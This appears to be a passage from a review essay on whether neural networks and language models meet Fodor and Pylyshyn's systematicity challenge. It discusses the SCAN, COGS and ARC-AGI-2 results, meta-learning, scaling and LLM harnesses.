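In support of the first reply, the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had pointed out that people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute such failures to limited resources, such as memory, rather than a missing ability. People easily follow "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause inside another. A defender of language models can make the same distinction. If a model combines two operations when it writes the intermediate result but not when it answers directly, it may have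 the ability to combine them but lack enough layers to do so in one pass.

In one of the many forms of the second reply, Paul Smolensky proposed that networks represent "coffee" differently in different contexts, with only a family resemblance between the versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this makes ordinary reasoning hard to explain. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" is the same relation each time, and nobody had specified a kind of similarity that could replace sameness here.

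Others built networks that perform structure-dependent operations directly on distributed representations, without first breaking a sentence into its parts as a Classical system would. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others that people had proposed as answers to the challenge, but objects that it was generally unclear whether they answered it. A network that handles both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" shows that networks can be systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied.

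### Able to learn a rule or bound to learn it

A network that can learn a systematic solution won't necessarily learn it. An experiment by Wilson and Frank (2023) in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* illustrates this. They trained 100 networks of each of several types on four examples. A string of nine a's mapped to "a", and the same string with a b in the middle mapped to "b". The other two examples swapped the letters.

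At least three rules fit this data, as the answer could be the middle symbol, the fifth symbol or the rarest symbol in the string. On new strings where the rules gave different answers, 79 of the 100 transformers always chose the rarest symbol, while 84 of the 100 convolutional networks always chose the fifth. No network of any type always chose the middle symbol. The transformers still tended to choose the rarest symbol after training on strings of different lengths, which fitted the middle and rarest rules equally well.

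So the outcome depends on both the data and which solutions a network tends to learn when several fit the data. A successful network shows that its architecture permits a systematic solution. Meeting the 1988 demand for a mechanism would also require explaining why training produces that solution rather than one of the alternatives.

### SCAN and its successors

For thirty years the dispute relied largely on thought experiments and small demonstrations. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a shared benchmark of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network has to translate into sequences of actions.

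In the command "jump around right", "jump" means JUMP, and "right" adds a right turn before it, giving RTURN JUMP. "Around" repeats this pair four times, so the jumper turns a full circle. The correct output is therefore RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. Adding "twice" to the command would double the output to sixteen actions.

The recurrent networks of that period, which read a command one word at a time, got 99.8% of commands right when the commands were split randomly between training and test. They failed on longer commands containing a verb that had appeared only by itself in training. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax again". Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could "mix and match" familiar pieces when training and test were similar, but had not learned the rules.

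In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) used only words with plenty of training examples, which ruled out the explanation that the networks had not learned enough about the new verb. They left out one kind of command with "right" at a time and kept all the matching commands with "left".

| Commands left out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | 98.43% |
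| Any verb with "opposite right" | 47.62% |
| Any verb with "right" alone | 23.49% |
| Any verb with "around right" | 2.46% |

In the first row, the network was trained on "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", and it readily extended the pattern to "jump". In the last row, it was trained on "around left" and "right" but never "around right", and it almost always failed. Examples with a single verb were enough to bring accuracy on "jump around right" close to 100%, but accuracy was only about 70% after 64 examples and peaked at 512. Loula and colleagues interpret the gradual rise as a sign that the network was collecting evidence about particular cases instead of finding the general rule.

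Some of the errors closely resemble the gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. One network carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but made a wrong turn on "walk around right" alone. The third row is also odd, because "jump right" is shorter and simpler than commands the network had mastered.

In COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, a network translates ordinary-looking sentences such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into logical formulas that show who did what. COGS tests 21 kinds of generalisation, most of them involving a noun or verb that appeared only once in training.

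Results on such tests vary widely with the training data. On a task similar to SCAN, Wilson and Frank found that every type of network they tried could apply familiar functions to held-out verbs, but only if those verbs had appeared with other functions in training. This dependence on coverage helps explain why one experiment can succeed and another fail with almost the same recurrent network or transformer.

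### A network that practises combining

Lake and Baroni claimed in 2023 that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They used a standard transformer but changed how it was trained, with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode had its own small invented language. The network received some instructions with their correct outputs, then had to produce the output for a new instruction. Word meanings changed from episode to episode, so memorising them did not help. The network had to work out from the examples what each word meant and combine the meanings.

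They gave people the same kind of task. Twenty-five participants studied 14 instructions made of nonsense words, whose outputs were rows of coloured circles, and then responded to ten new instructions. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation on the words around them. One word, "zup", appeared only by itself in the examples, as "jump" does in the hard version of SCAN.

| | People | Network |
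|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the rules exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for outputs longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word for word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When it gave its most probable answer each time, it got everything right. These results are for the most systematic of ten training runs.

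Lake and Baroni wanted to model human errors too, so during training they replaced some correct answers with typical human mistakes, at roughly the rate they had observed in people. This makes the similar overall accuracy less surprising. A symbolic model given the right rules and the same biases predicted people's answers about equally well. The perfect score matters more for the 1988 argument, because it shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to use new words systematically from a handful of examples.

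The method also reduced error rates on SCAN and COGS to below 1% in tests of new words and new combinations of words. These tests did not involve new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni generated varied episodes from the benchmarks by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, such as two verbs. This teaches the network that any verb can take the place of any other, which is much of what a systematic learner has to discover in SCAN.

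Critics have since tested the network within Lake and Baroni's own set-up. They report that it also behaves unsystematically, in ways that don't resemble human errors, and that some of its answers ignore the structure of the instruction. This objection is serious because the 1988 argument is about gaps in ability, and a network can have such gaps and still get a high average score.

The experiment also tests a different ability from the fine-tuning experiments, because the meaning of "zup" is in the prompt. A network that can combine meanings from the prompt may still be unable to combine operations stored in its weights.

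### Scale and coverage

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) obtained good results without special training episodes. They used plain feedforward networks, which are simpler than transformers. Each task took a few tables of numbers, called modules, from a fixed set, added them together with different weights, and used the sum to transform an input. The network received the input and a description of the task, and had to predict the output.

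With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the networks explained 95 to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on held-out tasks. Large enough networks did about equally well whether the task was described by a list of modules, an instruction in words or a few worked examples. Larger networks did better on new tasks, even though they also had more capacity to memorise the training tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

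A proof helps to explain this. To approximate every task in such a family with an error of at most ε, a network needs a number of units that grows as 1/√ε + M, where M is the number of modules. Memorising each task separately would take exponentially many, so for large families the general solution needs far fewer. But the proof shows only that the general solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues leave open the question of when training is guaranteed to find it.

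The networks couldn't use a module that never appeared in training. They also did badly if the modules fell into separate groups that never appeared together, because several different sets of modules would then fit the training data equally well. They did worse when a few modules were very rare in training, but not when a few were much more common than the rest.

The grammar experiment seems to have broken the rule about separate groups. If the letters in its results table stand for the transformations they appear to, raising 1, extraposition and passive 1 combine only with one another in the training pairs, and the others combine only among themselves. But the transformations in each held-out pair belong to the same group, so this probably isn't why the model failed on those pairs.

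A more basic reason not to expect Redhardt and colleagues' success to carry over to grammar is that their modules combine by addition, so their order makes no difference and no module has to work on another's output. In grammar, forming a passive question requires question formation to work on the output of the passive.

"Scale" can also mean either more examples or more varied ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found that accuracy in simple image tasks fell by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations, and that more images of the same combinations were not enough to fix this. More variety in the classes helped, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. This agrees with Redhardt and colleagues, who scaled their data by adding new tasks rather than repeating old ones.

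### Does practice meet the challenge or concede it?

One of Lake and Baroni's control experiments weakens the claim that they refuted the 1988 argument. They trained the same transformer on episodes in which the new instruction was always a copy of one of the examples. This network scored −1,586 at predicting people's answers, compared with −1,927 for random guessing and −358 for the full method. The two networks had the same architecture, but only the one trained with the full method learned to combine words as people do. The difference came from the training episodes, which Lake and Baroni chose.

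Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that anyone who accepts this concedes their point about architecture, because a transformer permits both systematic and unsystematic solutions, and something other than the architecture has to determine which one it learns.

But learning might be the missing mechanism. If ordinary experience always contains enough mixed combinations, and networks reliably learn the general solution from such data, then no punctate minds would develop even though the architecture allows them. Lake and Baroni don't go this far. They describe their method as a model of adult skills, not of how people acquire them.

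The Classical explanation also depends on an assumption from outside the architecture. To derive "the girl loves John" from "John loves the girl", it assumes that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and can go in either position. A system of symbols could instead have one category for subjects and another for objects, with "John" only in the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through such a stage, but this is an empirical finding and does not follow from the use of symbols. If the Classical view can rely on people having the right categories, it seems unfair to forbid connectionists from relying on people having the right experience.

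The amount of training matters, though, because a network that has to be trained on every combination is only memorising them. Redhardt and colleagues' definition of compositional generalisation therefore requires the number of training tasks to grow less than exponentially with the number of components in a task. A network that meets this condition must be using something more general than memory for most combinations.

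*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a little practice at combining steps can help models, but only to a limited extent. Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters learned from single-step programs and then had to solve problems that needed two steps. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. After single-step training alone, or with randomly chosen two-step examples added, the models solved between 0 and 2.2% of the problems. With 100 well-chosen two-step examples, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 17.0%, the 8-billion one 18.3% and the 32-billion one 25.4%.

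The useful examples were "irreducible", meaning that no shortcut could replace the two steps. When the researchers swapped some of them for reducible ones but kept the total at 100, performance steadily got worse. This fits with composition equivalence, since a model can fit a reducible example with a single step, without learning to combine two.

A hundred examples are too few to list all the two-step programs, so these models had learned something that carried over to new ones. Yet even the largest model failed on three quarters of the problems after 64 attempts. Practice on combinations can explain how a particular network became more systematic, but it has not yet made these fine-tuned models as reliable as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed people are.

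### Small fine-tuned models and current systems

Pretraining gives language models far more varied practice than any of these experiments does. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews tests of what models learn about grammar from pretraining. In one test, researchers replaced the content words in sentences with random ones, so that the sentences were still grammatical but meaningless. Even older recurrent models still usually matched the verb to its subject, with only slightly lower accuracy, so they weren't just relying on familiar phrases.

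Other tests in the review found gaps. GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, handled reflexive pronouns well in several constructions. But in sentences such as "The king promised the girls to introduce himself", it chose between "himself" and "themselves" no better than chance, because it tended to match the pronoun to the nearest noun. A low score can also reflect the test's format. GPT-3 did poorly when researchers asked it whether sentences were grammatical. On the same sentences, language models did almost perfectly on most kinds of grammar when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to a correct and an incorrect version. The unfamiliar labels in the grammar experiment raise the same concern about format.

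Current systems are much stronger at recombination. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles built partly to test whether a solver can combine several rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then transform a new grid in the same way. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

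The 3% does not show that language models can't combine rules, because a system that now solves almost all of these puzzles is combining rules in arrangements it has very probably not seen before. But it uses extended reasoning, so it can write down a possible rule, try it on the examples and correct it. The examples also stay in the prompt throughout.

An ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't measure how well a model combines operations it learned in fine-tuning, as Llama had to in the grammar experiment, or how well it combines them in a direct answer. The benchmark also doesn't score the individual rules separately, so there is no product baseline to show whether combining them made the puzzles harder.

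The high score is therefore compatible with the failures of small fine-tuned models. The puzzles can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do well if someone fine-tuned it on ten new transformations and asked it to answer held-out pairs directly. It might, and its size and training give some reason to expect it to do better than an 8-billion-parameter model.

### The network and the program around it

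Many current systems place the model inside a harness, a program that controls what text the model receives, runs the code the model writes and can call the model again. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies whether a harness can do some of the generalising. In its main example, the harness keeps a long document outside the prompt, and the model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, passes each piece to a new call of the model and combines the answers.

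Suppose the task is to count certain kinds of question in a long list. The model can write a loop that labels each short batch of questions in a separate call to the network and then adds up the labels. If the list becomes eight times as long, the loop makes eight times as many calls, but each call still receives a similar short batch, so every call is familiar to the network even though the task as a whole is new.

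Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better in training, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long tasks. The harness also helped when the subject matter changed but the task could still be divided up in the same way. On eight harder benchmarks that did not share the structure of the training tasks, the average gain from this training was only 7 points for the 30-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for a stronger one.

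They also tested whether the model could combine whole solutions into a larger one. They chose 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and gave it random sequences of four, in which solving one task unlocked the next. If the tasks didn't affect one another, it should have completed about 90% of the sequences (0.975⁴), or more, since it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%. The model was working through all four tasks in one growing record, which had become unfamiliar. After further training taught it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system, it completed 77.5%. Telling it to do this without the further training lowered the completion rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

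A loop treats every item the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for this kind of guarantee, but here it comes from a programming language that operates on structured symbols. The combined system is therefore systematic partly because it contains a Classical component. That is no problem for someone who wants a reliable system, though it doesn't show that the network would be systematic on its own.

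The programming language explains only part of the results. The network still has to detect that a task can be divided, write the right loop and label each item correctly, and nothing guarantees that it will. The drop to 47.2% shows that even a correct hint about how to divide the task can lower performance.

Written steps are an intermediate case, because the network does both transformations itself and the text only stores the result of the first. It seems reasonable to credit the ability to the network together with its written steps, much as we say a person can multiply large numbers on paper.

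But people can understand "the girl loves John" without working it out on paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing an ability that people use in conversation without apparent effort, and a direct answer is closer to that than a page of reasoning or a program. Requiring a direct answer may even be too strict, because a listener can silently repeat a difficult sentence before answering, and a network that has to start its answer after one pass cannot.
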